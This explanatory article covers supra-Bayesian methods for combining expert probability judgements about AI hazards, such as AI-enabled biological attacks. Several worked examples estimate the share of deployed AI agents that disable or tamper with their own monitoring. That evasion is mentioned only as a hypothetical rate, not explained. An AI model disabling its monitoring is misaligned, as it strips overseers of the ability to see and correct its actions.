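# Supra-Bayesian aggregation: treating expert opinions about AI hazards as evidence

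## What does it mean to treat an expert's opinion as evidence?

Supra-Bayesian aggregation combines the opinions of several experts into one probability. The decision maker, meaning the person or body that needs the probability, starts with its own estimate and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the experts' opinions, as a scientist would update on measurements. Statisticians and decision analysts developed the method from the late 1960s onward for problems where data are scarce and specialists disagree. Judging the danger of an AI system is a hard problem of this kind.

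Suppose a public body must decide whether a new AI model raises the chance of a biological attack above a level it can tolerate. The leading AI companies already face this question because they have all adopted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call on them to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the wording of the companies' thresholds into numbers by multiplying the number of attempted attacks per year by their chance of success and the harm from each success. They could fill in these terms for cyberattacks, though many of the values were their own illustrative guesses. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support a figure.

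That leaves asking people who know the field. Risk analysts call the formal version expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes it as a set of methods for extracting and aggregating expert judgements to produce probabilities. The workshop participants thought specialists in the relevant science were the most valid source but were scarce, and they discussed skilled forecasters and language models that simulate experts as partial substitutes.

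Experts disagree widely about these risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a panel of 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. If the body's limit were 0.1% a year, the first group would put the risk at a twentieth of the limit or lower, and the second at ten times the limit or higher. Estimates of the broader risk of an existential catastrophe from AI vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk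 and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and Yann LeCun's as effectively zero. None of these people has a scored record of forecasting large AI-enabled attacks or AI catastrophes, because none has happened yet.

The body could take the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, or a weighted average that counts some experts more than others. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, describe averages as simple, quick and auditable. But an average doesn't separately account for what the body believed beforehand. It also ignores anything the body knows about the experts, for instance that some habitually exaggerate or that many rely on the same few studies.

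In the other approach, the decision maker estimates how likely the experts would be to give these answers if the risk were high, and how likely if it were low. If the answers are much more likely under a high risk, they are evidence for a high risk, and Bayes' theorem determines how much the decision maker should raise their own probability that the risk is high.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose one expert inspects an AI system to judge whether it is dangerous, then either raises an alarm or stays silent. The decision maker thinks she would raise an alarm for 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Before hearing from her, the decision maker gives this system a 10% probability of being dangerous, called the prior. The 60% and the 20% belong to the likelihood, which is the decision maker's probability that the expert would give a particular report if a given answer were true.

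She raises the alarm. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and she would raise the alarm on 60 of them. She would also raise it on 180 of the 900 safe systems. So 60 of her 240 alarms would be correct, and the decision maker's posterior, the probability after her report that the system is dangerous, is 25%.

The sum is shorter in odds, meaning the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form Bayes' theorem reads:

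posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the report if dangerous ÷ probability of the report if safe)

The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is 60/20 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 3 gives 3/9, which is a probability of 25% again. The expert's opinion affects the result only through this ratio. A decision maker who began at 1% would multiply their odds by the same 3 and finish at about 2.9%, so two people can agree on how strong the alarm is as evidence and still reach very different probabilities.

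Her silence would also have been evidence. She stays silent for 40% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones, so silence is half as likely when a system is dangerous. It would have lowered the probability of danger from 10% to about 5%.

A high rate of warnings about dangerous systems means little unless the decision maker also knows how often the expert warns about safe ones. Suppose she raises the alarm over every system she sees. Both percentages are then 100, the ratio is 1, and the decision maker stays at 10%. Her alarm carries no information, even though she has never missed a dangerous system. If she instead warns about 95% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones, her alarm raises the 10% only to 10.5%.

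The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale the multiplication becomes addition. The prior of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, the alarm adds ln 3 = 1.10, and the total of −1.10 corresponds to 25%. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero. The scale is convenient for rare hazards because it separates small probabilities that look alike as percentages, such as 1% (−4.6) and 0.005% (−9.9).

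It also shows that "the average" is ambiguous. If three experts answer 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% (the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the outbreak panel), the arithmetic mean of their answers is 0.44%, while averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.11%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer and very little on the lowest.

### Bias, spread and correlation

Experts on AI hazards usually state a number, so the likelihood has to cover every number they might have stated. A convenient way to build one is to describe how reports miss the truth. Write x_i for the log-odds that expert i states and θ for the true log-odds, which one can think of as the figure that an ideal judge with all the available evidence would give. Then

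x_i = θ + b + e_i

Here b is a bias that the whole panel shares, and e_i is the expert's individual error. A bias is a tendency to report too high or too low. Spread is the typical size of the individual error, apart from any bias.

Suppose the true log-odds are −6, a probability of 0.25%, and the panel shares a bias of +1. An expert whose own error is +0.5 states −4.5, or 1.1%. A colleague whose error is −1.5 states −6.5, or 0.15%. As the organisers recruit more experts, the individual errors tend to cancel but the shared bias remains, so the mean of the stated log-odds settles near −5, or 0.67%, rather than the true 0.25%.

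This can happen to a good panel. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial in which novices tried to complete three laboratory tasks. The median prediction for novices with access to language models was a 27% success rate, but the actual rate was 5.2%, a difference of 1.9 in log-odds. The median was 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists, with biosecurity experts in between, so averaging the three groups would not have removed the error. One question is not enough to tell whether the panel would err in the same direction on another.

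Correlation is the degree to which two experts err in the same direction on the same question. French, in *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, traces it to a common science base and similar education and experiences, and adds that experts' judgements also correlate with the decision maker's own. In the alarm example, if a second expert with the same error rates raises the alarm independently, the odds triple again, from 1/3 to 1, which brings the probability to 50%. If that expert only read the first one's memo and repeated it, the probability should stay at 25%. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, considered this dependence the main obstacle to combining opinions, and showed that a group of dependent experts can be worth the same as a smaller group of independent ones.

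An expert is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about ten in every hundred events she calls 10% likely happen. Organisers test this with calibration questions, whose answers they know and she does not. Calibration alone does not make her opinion useful. If a tenth of all systems are dangerous and she gives each a 10% chance of being dangerous, she is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help anyone identify the dangerous ones.

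Averaging and updating treat an expert's poor score differently. The most widely used weighted average, risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical model, weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. As Hartley and French point out, an expert with a consistent bias scores badly on these questions and so has almost no influence on the result. A decision maker who treats the expert's answers as evidence can correct them instead. If the expert reliably states log-odds one unit too high, a report of −4 counts as −5, which removes the bias without discarding what she knows. Some object that experts are less accountable for numbers someone else has adjusted. The reply is that leaving a known error in place means ignoring useful information.

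### Where the idea came from

The problem of combining expert opinions predates the supra-Bayesian method. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, described a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must merge their probability distributions into one before any formal analysis. He compared several ways to do this, some using formulas and others using feedback or group discussion.

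Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented a Bayesian theory of expert use that he called the first to be wholly consistent with the subjectivist view, on which a probability expresses someone's state of information. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, summarizes Morris's central idea by comparing consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The expert's probability reflects what she knows, but the decision maker treats it as an instrument reading, uncertain until it arrives and informative to the extent that it depends on the truth. Valsecchi also gives a way to find the likelihood by introspection. The decision maker imagines an honest clairvoyant who reveals that the event will occur, and asks what the expert would then probably have said.

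Later writers usually credit the name "supra-Bayesian" to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1976 of a "supra decision maker". *Supra* is Latin for "above", and the decision maker is above the panel in the sense that they hold probabilities about the experts' probabilities. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this approach from two others. One sets properties that any combining rule must have, such as returning the common answer when all the experts agree, and the other looks for the distribution closest to all the experts' distributions at once.

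Morris's best-known result, from *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), applies to one calibrated expert who gives a whole distribution for a continuous quantity. The decision maker should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior, point by point, and rescale the product so that it integrates to one.

Suppose the decision maker's prior for the log-odds θ is a bell curve centred on −6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the expert's is centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 1. Each curve is weighted by its precision, the inverse square of its standard deviation, so the expert's counts four times as much as the prior. Multiplying the two gives a bell curve centred on −4.4, a probability of about 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. It is narrower than either original curve, as it should be if the decision maker and the expert each had information that the other lacked.

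That condition matters because the multiplication can otherwise make the decision maker more confident without any new information. Valsecchi, following the decision analyst Simon French, mentions the ultimate yes-man, who repeats the decision maker's own opinion back. If the decision maker treats him as a calibrated expert with fresh information, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.4. Morris also derived a multiplicative rule for several experts, in which the decision maker treats the panel's joint information as the statement of a single calibrated expert. Somebody still has to judge how much of that information the experts have in common.

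### Why the likelihood is the hard part

Bayes' theorem is uncontroversial, but its inputs are hard to choose, the likelihood more so than the prior. A regulator can state its own prior. When no particular decision maker is close to the work, Hartley and French recommend a prior that carries as little information as possible, so that the result represents what a rational scientist would believe after hearing the experts. The likelihood has no such fallback, and they say the key challenge is calculating it. They give this difficulty and the method's sensitivity to its inputs as reasons why practitioners have used Bayesian methods less often than averaging. Early Bayesian models treated the experts as interchangeable and ignored their calibration, and they often produced very narrow, overconfident posteriors.

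The original example shows this sensitivity when only the expert's false-alarm rate changes. With a prior of 10% and an expert who catches 60% of dangerous systems, her alarm raises the probability of danger to 12% if her false-alarm rate is 50%, to the original 25% if it is 20%, and to 57% if it is 5%. Two regulators who hear the same alarm and share the same prior can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about her false-alarm rate. They may have no way to settle the disagreement, since an alarm usually leads people to add safeguards, and nobody can then observe whether the system would have done harm without them.

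Combining sensor readings is easier than combining expert opinions, because engineers can test a sensor against known targets. In the case that Koliander and colleagues regard as the most important in practice, whoever combines the reports knows the likelihood function behind each of them. A biosecurity expert has professional experience but no comparable test record, and Valsecchi lists the lack of evidence about an expert's performance as a predictor among the method's main difficulties.

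She adds that the Bayesian approach usually assumes that experts report honestly, whereas game theorists have shown that an expert whose interests differ from the decision maker's will not reveal everything they know. The decision maker can account for some of this in the likelihood. A warning from a developer's own employee, who has reasons to stay quiet, probably has a low false-alarm rate and so deserves more weight than the same warning from someone who benefits from giving it. But the decision maker must also judge how large that adjustment should be.

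Waiting for a track record would not help much either, because when events are rare it takes a long time to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If one forecaster gives a large outbreak a probability of 0.005% each year and another gives it 1%, a year without an outbreak favours the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 (99.995% to 99%). An outbreak would favour the higher forecast by 200 to 1, but by then the warning would be too late. It would take about 110 consecutive years without an outbreak to build up the factor of 3 that one alarm supplied in the example.

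## How is an expert's stated probability turned into a likelihood?

Two percentages are enough to describe an expert who can only raise an alarm or stay silent. But an expert who states a probability could have chosen any number between 0 and 1, so the decision maker has to say how likely each number was. Statisticians usually do this with a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the expert's log-odds.

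The curve describes different things depending on whether the decision maker wants to forecast an event, such as a particular AI system turning out to be dangerous, or estimate a quantity, such as the share of AI agents that will disable their own monitoring in a given year. An expert could answer "1%" in either case, but it would be a different kind of evidence. In an example worked out below, two experts both say 1%, and the decision maker ends up at about 1.3% if the experts are estimating a quantity and at 0.09% if they are forecasting an event.

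### When the question is whether something will happen

The standard model for events comes from the statisticians Simon French and Dennis Lindley. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) works through an early version for a single expert.

The decision maker expects the expert's stated log-odds x to follow a normal distribution, with mean m1 if the system is dangerous and a lower mean, m0, if it is safe. The standard deviation s is the same in both cases and measures how much the expert's reports vary from one system to another.

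Lindley and colleagues gave two reasons for working in log-odds. Log-odds, like a normal distribution, have no upper or lower limit, whereas probabilities stop at 0 and 1. People also tend to be more precise, in absolute terms, about probabilities near 0 or 1 than about those near one half, so a constant error is more plausible on the log-odds scale.

The height of a normal curve with mean m at the point x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2s²). Dividing the height of the "dangerous" curve by the height of the "safe" curve gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is

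ln(likelihood ratio) = [(x − m0)² − (x − m1)²] / 2s²

When one multiplies out the squares, the x² terms cancel, and what remains is a straight line in x. Adding it to the prior log-odds gives the update:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + (m1 − m0)(x − (m1 + m0)/2) / s²

A report equal to the midpoint, (m1 + m0)/2, leaves the probability of danger unchanged. A higher report raises it and a lower one reduces it. The size of the change depends on how well the expert separates dangerous systems from safe ones, m1 − m0, compared with the variance of her reports, s².

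Suppose the decision maker expects the expert to report log-odds of about 1 (73%) for a dangerous system and about −3 (4.7%) for a safe one. The decision maker's prior is 10%, and the expert also says 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds. A report of −1 would leave the prior unchanged, and hers is 1.2 lower. If her reports have a standard deviation of s = 2, the update is 4 × (−1.2)/4 = −1.2, which takes the prior from −2.2 to −3.4, or about 3.2%. With s = 3, the update is only −0.53, and the posterior is about 6.1%.

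An expert's report can change the decision maker's probability of danger even when the two numbers match. Here both are 10%, but the decision maker expected her to say about 73% if the system were dangerous and 4.7% if it were safe. Her report is much closer to the figure for a safe system. With s = 2, a report of 10% is 3.3 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one, so it is evidence of safety. The decision maker's own 10% summarized what they knew before she spoke, so her report is a new observation that they still have to take into account.

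| Expert's report | Posterior if s = 2 | Posterior if s = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| 27% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 23% | 15% |
| 90% | 73% | 32% |

The result depends on m1 and m0, so a decision maker who finds it unbelievable should check them, for example by working out which reports the model treats as normal. With s = 2, about 95% of the expert's reports should fall between 4.7% and 99.3% for dangerous systems, and between 0.1% and 73% for safe ones. If those ranges look wrong, the inputs need to change. A decision maker who thinks the expert would give high numbers less often might set m1 to −0.2 and m0 to −4.2 instead. The break-even report is then 10%, so her report of 10% doesn't change the decision maker's probability.

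Lindley and colleagues assumed equal spreads partly because the general case involves untidy algebra for little extra insight. But if the spreads differ, the x² terms no longer cancel, and a higher report can be weaker evidence of danger. Suppose the expert's reports have a standard deviation of 1 for dangerous systems and 3 for safe ones, with the same means of 1 and −3. A report of 73% then multiplies the odds of danger by about 7, but a report of 99.3% divides them by almost 30, because under these assumptions she is much more likely to give such an extreme report about a safe system. Few decision makers believe this about a real expert, and a common s rules it out.

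### What she believes and what she says

An expert's stated number can differ from the truth because she has judged the system badly or because she has put her judgement into numbers badly. Lindley and colleagues separated these two errors by assuming that the expert has an underlying coherent opinion (one that obeys the laws of probability) and that her stated number is an imperfect measurement of it. The decision maker then needs one distribution for the expert's underlying opinion if the event is true, another if it is false, and a third for how far her stated number differs from that opinion.

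In their worked example, the prior is 50%. The expert's underlying log-odds average +1 when the event is true and −1 when it is false, with a standard deviation of 1. Her stated log-odds vary around her underlying log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total variance is s² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the update multiplies her stated log-odds by 2/1.25 = 1.6. A stated probability of 67% gives a posterior of 75%, and a stated 82% gives 92%.

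They also calculated what she probably believed when she gave these answers. If she said 67%, the best estimate of her real opinion is 66%, and if she said 82%, it is 80%. These estimates are slightly lower than her answers because an unusually high answer is probably in part an error in expressing her opinion. When she says 82%, the decision maker therefore thinks that she believes 80% and that the event has a 92% chance of happening. These figures are compatible because 80% is an estimate of her opinion and 92% is the decision maker's own probability after treating her answer as evidence about the event.

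An extreme case is a weather forecaster who always says 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one. Anyone who knows this pattern can be certain of rain when they hear 60%, even though it sounds like a weak opinion. If the forecaster's reports vary around those values with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, a report of 60% still raises a prior probability of rain from 50% to 99.97%. How confident an expert sounds matters much less than how much her reports differ between when the event happens and when it doesn't.

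An expert need not be equally good at recognising when a hypothesis is true and when it is false. Lindley and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who recognises appendicitis more easily than the other causes of abdominal pain. The doctor's average log-odds might be far above zero when the patient has appendicitis and only a little below zero when the patient does not. The same could easily be true of an AI evaluator, since a system that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it is capable of the task, while a system that fails may only have needed better instructions.

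### Correcting an overconfident expert

Lindley and colleagues found that the decision maker should simply adopt the expert's number when two conditions hold. The break-even report must equal the decision maker's prior log-odds, and the distance m1 − m0 must equal the variance s². They said they knew of no simple interpretation of the variance condition, even when the prior is 50%.

It later got one. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, rewrote the French-Lindley model in terms of an expert's bias, calibration and accuracy. Following a 1982 paper by Lindley, he calls the ratio

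κ = (m1 − m0) / s²

the calibration coefficient. He defines the bias b as the break-even report minus the prior log-odds. The update for a single expert becomes

posterior log-odds = κ × (x − b) + (1 − κ) × prior log-odds

If an expert has κ = 1 and no bias, the decision maker can adopt her number as it stands. An overconfident expert's reports are more extreme than her knowledge justifies, so her κ is below 1 and the formula pulls her report towards the prior. An underconfident expert, such as the weather forecaster, has a κ above 1, and the formula pushes her report further from the prior. At κ = 0 an expert's report carries no information, so the decision maker keeps the prior.

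With a prior of 10% and an unbiased expert with κ = 0.5, a report of 50% gives a posterior of 25%, and a report of 0.1% gives 1%. Correcting for her overconfidence moves both reports towards the prior, which lowers the alarming one and raises the reassuring one. This matters for rare hazards because someone who instead shrinks the 0.1% report towards 50%, which feels like the neutral answer, will get around 3% with the same κ.

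The expert in the table above has a bias of 1.2, since her break-even report is −1 and the prior is −2.2. With s = 2 her coefficient is exactly 1, so the decision maker only subtracts the bias from her report. With s = 3 it is 0.44, so more than half the weight stays on the prior.

The prior drops out of the formula when κ = 1. Kahn treats the prior as background information that the decision maker and all the experts share, so each expert's report already contains it, and adding it again would count it twice. A decision maker with private knowledge should keep the common prior and enter that knowledge as if it were one more expert's report. A public body, for example, should include published incident figures in the common prior but enter separately a confidential test result that the experts haven't seen.

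Forecasting researchers use almost the same correction without the Bayesian derivation. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) discusses the linear log-odds function, which stretches or shrinks a forecaster's log-odds and shifts them by a constant. The French-Lindley model leads to the same kind of straight line, and also determines its slope and intercept if the decision maker can supply m1, m0 and s. If they can supply only the average report they expect, Bayes' theorem with one further consistency condition leads to a weighted average of probabilities instead.

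### When the question is how large something is

Now suppose the decision maker wants to know what share of deployed AI agents will disable their own monitoring at least once in a year. Write θ for the log-odds of that share. A sufficiently thorough audit could discover the true share, and the expert's estimate misses it by some amount, as the equation x = θ + b + e describes. Because the unknown is now a point on a scale, the decision maker needs a likelihood for every possible θ, not only for "yes" and "no".

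In the normal error model, e has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed it for several sources whose errors may be correlated, and found that the result is quite sensitive to the correlation. With a single expert it is simpler. If the decision maker's prior for θ is a normal distribution with centre c and standard deviation t, the posterior is also normal, with

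centre = [c/t² + (x − b)/s²] / [1/t² + 1/s²]

precision = 1/t² + 1/s²

The centre is an average of the prior and the corrected report, each weighted by its precision. When b is zero, this is Morris's rule for a calibrated expert.

In the earlier example of that rule, a prior centred on −6 (standard deviation 2) and a report of −4 (standard deviation 1) gave a posterior centred on −4.4, or a rate of 1.2%. If the decision maker knows that the expert overstates by one unit, the centre drops to −5.2, or 0.55%. The posterior is equally narrow in both cases because the decision maker can simply subtract a bias of known size. Usually, though, they know its size only roughly. If their best estimate is still one unit, but with a standard deviation of 1, the added variance raises s² from 1 to 2 and halves the weight of the expert's report. The centre then moves to −5.3, and the posterior's standard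 deviation rises from 0.9 to 1.15.

An overconfident expert gives too narrow a range for an uncertain quantity. Hartley and French widen the range with inflation factors, adapting a method by Clemen and Lichtendahl. The expert states a low, a middle and a high value, such as her 5%, 50% and 95% points. The decision maker keeps the middle value and multiplies its distance to each of the other two by an inflation factor. If she says 4, 6 and 10 incidents a year and both factors are 1.5, the corrected values are 3, 6 and 12. The factors can differ, so the method can handle an expert who is overconfident only about how bad things could get. But three values are too few to correct both the width and the middle, and Hartley and French warn that trying to do so would produce an answer determined almost entirely by the priors.

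A decision maker sometimes needs a number other than the centre of the posterior. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) compares a policymaker who wants to know what proportion of a city has Covid-19 with a doctor who wants the probability that the next patient has it. The doctor's probability is the mean of the posterior distribution over that proportion. For rare hazards, the mean can be much higher than the middle of the distribution, because a small chance of a high rate raises it a lot.

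In the example, the prior for the rate of tampering has a median of 0.25%, but the chance that any one agent will tamper is 1.4%. After the expert's report, assuming no bias, the median is 1.2% and the chance for one agent is 1.8%. Her report therefore multiplied the median by almost five but raised the chance for one agent by less than a third, because it made moderately high rates look more likely and very high rates less likely. A regulator who compared only the medians would think the news was much worse than it is.

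### What agreement means

In *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters*, Clemen and Winkler (1990) define the unanimity principle: if two forecasters agree on a probability, the decision maker should adopt it. They compared a variety of Bayesian models by whether the models obey this principle, then checked the models against a large set of weather forecasts.

In the quantity model, agreement confirms the stated value. If two experts both report log-odds of −4 for a rate, the posterior concentrates more tightly around −4, and only the prior can keep its center from reaching −4. The center never moves past −4, just as two thermometers that both read 20° give no reason to think the temperature is 25°.

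In the event model, the posterior can be more extreme than every expert's report. Kahn gives the example of two slightly overconfident experts (κ = 0.9) who say 70% and 80% when the prior is 50%. If their errors are independent, the posterior is 88%, because separate evidence moved each expert away from 50%. If their errors are almost perfectly correlated, the posterior is 76%, close to the simple average. Babic and colleagues describe a company whose heads of marketing, finance and operations each put the probability of breaking even at 97%. The three probably rely on largely separate information, so their reports together justify a probability above 97%. Averaging the reports gives only 97% because it ignores some of that information.

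Whether the reports raise or lower the probability depends on the prior. Suppose the prior for some AI accident is 10%, and two unbiased experts with κ = 1 and independent errors both say 1%. Each report lowers the log-odds by 2.4. Together they lower the probability to 0.09%, less than a tenth of what either expert said. Suppose instead that the same two reports are estimates of an annual rate, that the prior is centred on 10% with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and that each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. The posterior is then centred on 1.3%. The two answers differ by a factor of 14, although the reports and the centre of the prior are the same.

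Which model is right depends on why the experts say 1%. The event model with independent errors fits if the experts have seen different evidence, for example if one has inspected the system's safeguards and the other has tested its abilities. Both can be right, and an accident that would have to overcome both the safeguards and the system's limited abilities is less likely than one that would have to overcome only one of them. The quantity model fits if both experts have read the same papers and are trying to work out what probability those papers support. Their agreement on 1% is then good evidence that the papers support 1%, but not that they support 0.09%.

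Experts on AI hazards are usually closer to the second description, so a decision maker who puts their forecasts into the event model has to include the correlation between their errors. If the decision maker can't estimate that correlation because they have no idea how much evidence the experts share, it's safer to keep the posterior within the range of the reports. Assuming independence would count the shared evidence more than once and make the posterior overconfident.

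### Counting an opinion as a number of cases

The normal models need a standard deviation in log-odds, and few experts or regulators have a feel for one. The Bernoulli model, also known as the equivalent-sample model, expresses an opinion as a number of observed cases. (A Bernoulli process is a series of yes-or-no trials with a constant chance of "yes", such as tosses of the same coin.)

In an example from Babic and colleagues, Ahmed has watched 100 tosses of a coin and seen 30 heads, while Beatrice has watched 10 and seen 3. Both put the chance of heads at 30%, but a few more tosses will hardly move Ahmed's figure and will move Beatrice's more. Babic and colleagues call this difference resilience. Someone who hears only "30%" from each of them can't tell how resilient either opinion is.

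The decision maker represents an opinion worth r "yes" cases out of n as a beta distribution, a probability distribution for proportions, with parameters r and n − r and a mean of r/n. To combine the opinion with new evidence, the decision maker adds the new "yes" cases to r and the new "no" cases to n − r.

Suppose a decision maker's prior for the rate of tampering is equivalent to having seen 1 case in 20 agents, and an expert puts the rate at 20%. If the decision maker treats her opinion as equivalent to observing 5 agents, it adds 1 case in 5, and the posterior mean is 2 in 25, or 8%. If they treat it as equivalent to observing 100 agents, it adds 20 cases in 100, and the posterior mean is 21 in 120, or 17.5%. If an audit then examines 50 more agents and finds no tampering, the 8% falls to 2.7% and the 17.5% falls to 12.4%.

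The number of cases can differ from the number the expert has actually seen. The opinion of an expert who has never audited an agent may still count as much as 15 cases, because she understands how companies train agents. But the decision maker then has to choose that number, and in the example that choice matters more than anything else.

The model does show where double counting comes from. If two opinions rest partly on the same cases, the decision maker should add the two experts' cases together and subtract the ones they share. Babic and colleagues show that the combined estimate can then differ from an estimate both experts share, even when they are estimating a quantity. Suppose each expert knows of 10 agents, 2 of which tampered with their monitoring, so both say 20%. If the 20 agents are all different, the combined figure is 4 in 20, still 20%. But if both experts know about the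 same 2 incidents and each has seen 8 different agents behave well, there are 2 incidents among 18 agents, or 11%.

Something like this probably happens with AI incidents. A striking failure gets published and every expert hears about it, while each company's uneventful deployments are known mainly to its own staff. If so, an average of the experts' rates will be too high, and adding experts won't correct it.

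Even a shared starting point can affect the combined estimate. A uniform prior treats every rate as equally likely and counts as one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no". If two experts both started from this prior and each reports 10% based on 10 cases, including the imaginary two, each has seen 8 real "no" cases and no real "yes". Counting the imaginary pair only once leaves 1 "yes" in 18 cases, or 5.6%. The thermometer comparison fails here because both experts had pulled their estimates towards 50% before reporting them.

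### When two experts are far apart

The normal error model works badly when experts disagree sharply. Suppose two experts estimate how many serious AI-enabled attacks a country's hospitals will suffer next year, and one says 2 while the other says 10. The decision maker has no strong prior and thinks each expert's error has a standard deviation of about 1.

The normal model puts the peak of the posterior at 6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. It gives a probability of more than 99% to the range from 4 to 8, even though neither expert thinks a value there is likely. The posterior would be equally narrow if the experts had said 5.9 and 6.1, because its width depends only on the assumed errors and not on how much the experts disagree. If the true figure is 6, both experts missed by four standard deviations, which under a normal distribution each would do about once in 16,000 reports. The posterior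 still peaks at 6 because the alternative, that one expert is right and the other is off by eight standard deviations, is far less likely under the model.

Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, considered several experts who each state a mean and a standard deviation for an unknown quantity. The usual procedure was least squares, which relies on normal errors, and he set out the advantages of using t-distributions instead. A t-distribution looks like a normal distribution but has heavier tails, so it allows for an occasional very large error. It arises naturally if the decision maker is unsure how accurate each expert is. She then treats an expert's stated standard deviation of 1 as one more piece of evidence about that expert's accuracy, which may be much worse than the figure suggests.

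With t-distributions the posterior height at a value θ is proportional to

[1 + (θ − 2)²/ν]^(−(ν+1)/2) × [1 + (θ − 10)²/ν]^(−(ν+1)/2)

when each expert's error has a scale of 1. The number ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are, and a lower ν means heavier tails. With ν = 3 the posterior has two peaks, at about 2.4 and 9.6, and each is 3.5 times as high as the curve at 6. The range from 4 to 8 now has a probability of only 22%. The model has concluded that one of the experts is probably badly wrong and that it can't tell which.

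The two peaks merge into one when the gap between the reports is no more than 2√ν times the scale, which is about 3.5 here. Experts who say 2 and 5 therefore produce a single peak at 3.5, the same place as in the normal model. A third opinion can also leave a single peak. If independent experts say 2, 3 and 10, the normal model puts its peak at the mean of 5, while the t model puts it at about 2.75 because the 10 has little effect.

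The t model discounts an expert whose probability is far from the others', which is also a danger, because she may have seen something they haven't. The decision maker can't tell from the three numbers whether she has or whether she made a mistake, and should ask her what she knows before letting the model discount her.

### Which model fits which question

Parry and colleagues asked their panel whether an outbreak of a given size would happen in 2028. That is a question about an event, as are whether a particular system will help someone build a weapon and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Such questions call for the French-Lindley model, with the calibration coefficient to correct for overconfident experts. The model also requires a value for m1, which represents what the expert would say if the catastrophe were really coming. This is hard to set for a hazard without precedent,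 and any value is a guess because nobody has seen how experts talk in that situation.

A decision maker who finds that guess impossible may prefer to ask what probability an ideal judge would give, knowing everything the experts know. The ideal judge's probability is then a quantity, θ, to which the normal error model applies. The drawback is that the model can't account for separate pieces of evidence that reinforce each other. This matters little for a catastrophe that experts assess from much the same arguments, but it matters a lot if each expert has tested a different part of a system.

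Success rates, costs and numbers of attacks are already quantities. One example is the success rate of novices in a laboratory trial, which the same panel overestimated. The normal error model works well for these if the experts' answers are reasonably close together. It is preferably applied on a log or log-odds scale, because people tend to miss small rates by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If auditors can count the cases, as they can with tampering by AI agents, the Bernoulli model is easier to explain and to update with new counts. If the experts fall into two camps, the decision maker can see both possibilities with the t-distribution, and can choose a safeguard that copes with 10 attacks a year rather than with 6, a number nobody predicted.

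## How much does each further expert add when experts share information?

Suppose five experts each say there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. If each has separate evidence, a decision maker who began at 1% should be almost certain that it is. One who began at 10% should stay there, and one who began at 50% should almost rule out danger.

These results follow from an assumption called conditional independence. It means that someone who already knew whether the system was dangerous could not use one expert's report to predict another's. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, derives the update for two such experts, assuming that the decision maker would adopt either one's probability if they heard only that one. For five experts who all give the same answer, it becomes

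posterior odds = prior odds × (expert's odds ÷ prior odds)^5

A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and the experts' 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which is 11 times as high. Each report multiplies the prior odds by 11, so five reports multiply them by 11^5, or 161,051, which gives odds of about 1,627 to 1 and a probability of 99.9%. With a prior of 10%, the reports change nothing because the experts' odds equal the prior odds. With a prior of 50%, each report divides the odds by 9, and five reports leave odds of 1 to 59,049, a probability of about 0.002%.

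The formula is right if the five people each found a different fault, each of which would on its own multiply the odds of danger by 11. But if all five moved from 1% to 10% because they read the same paper, the formula counts that paper five times, whereas counting it once gives a 10% probability of danger.

Experts on most panels share some of their evidence but not all of it. One way to avoid counting the shared evidence repeatedly, which Weatherson takes from earlier work by Easwaran and colleagues, is to update on it first. If the published papers justify moving from 1% to 8%, and each expert's private evidence moves her from 8% to 10%, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.28. The five reports together raise the probability to 23%. Weatherson objects that a decision maker who lacks the experts' training often can't tell which evidence they have in common.

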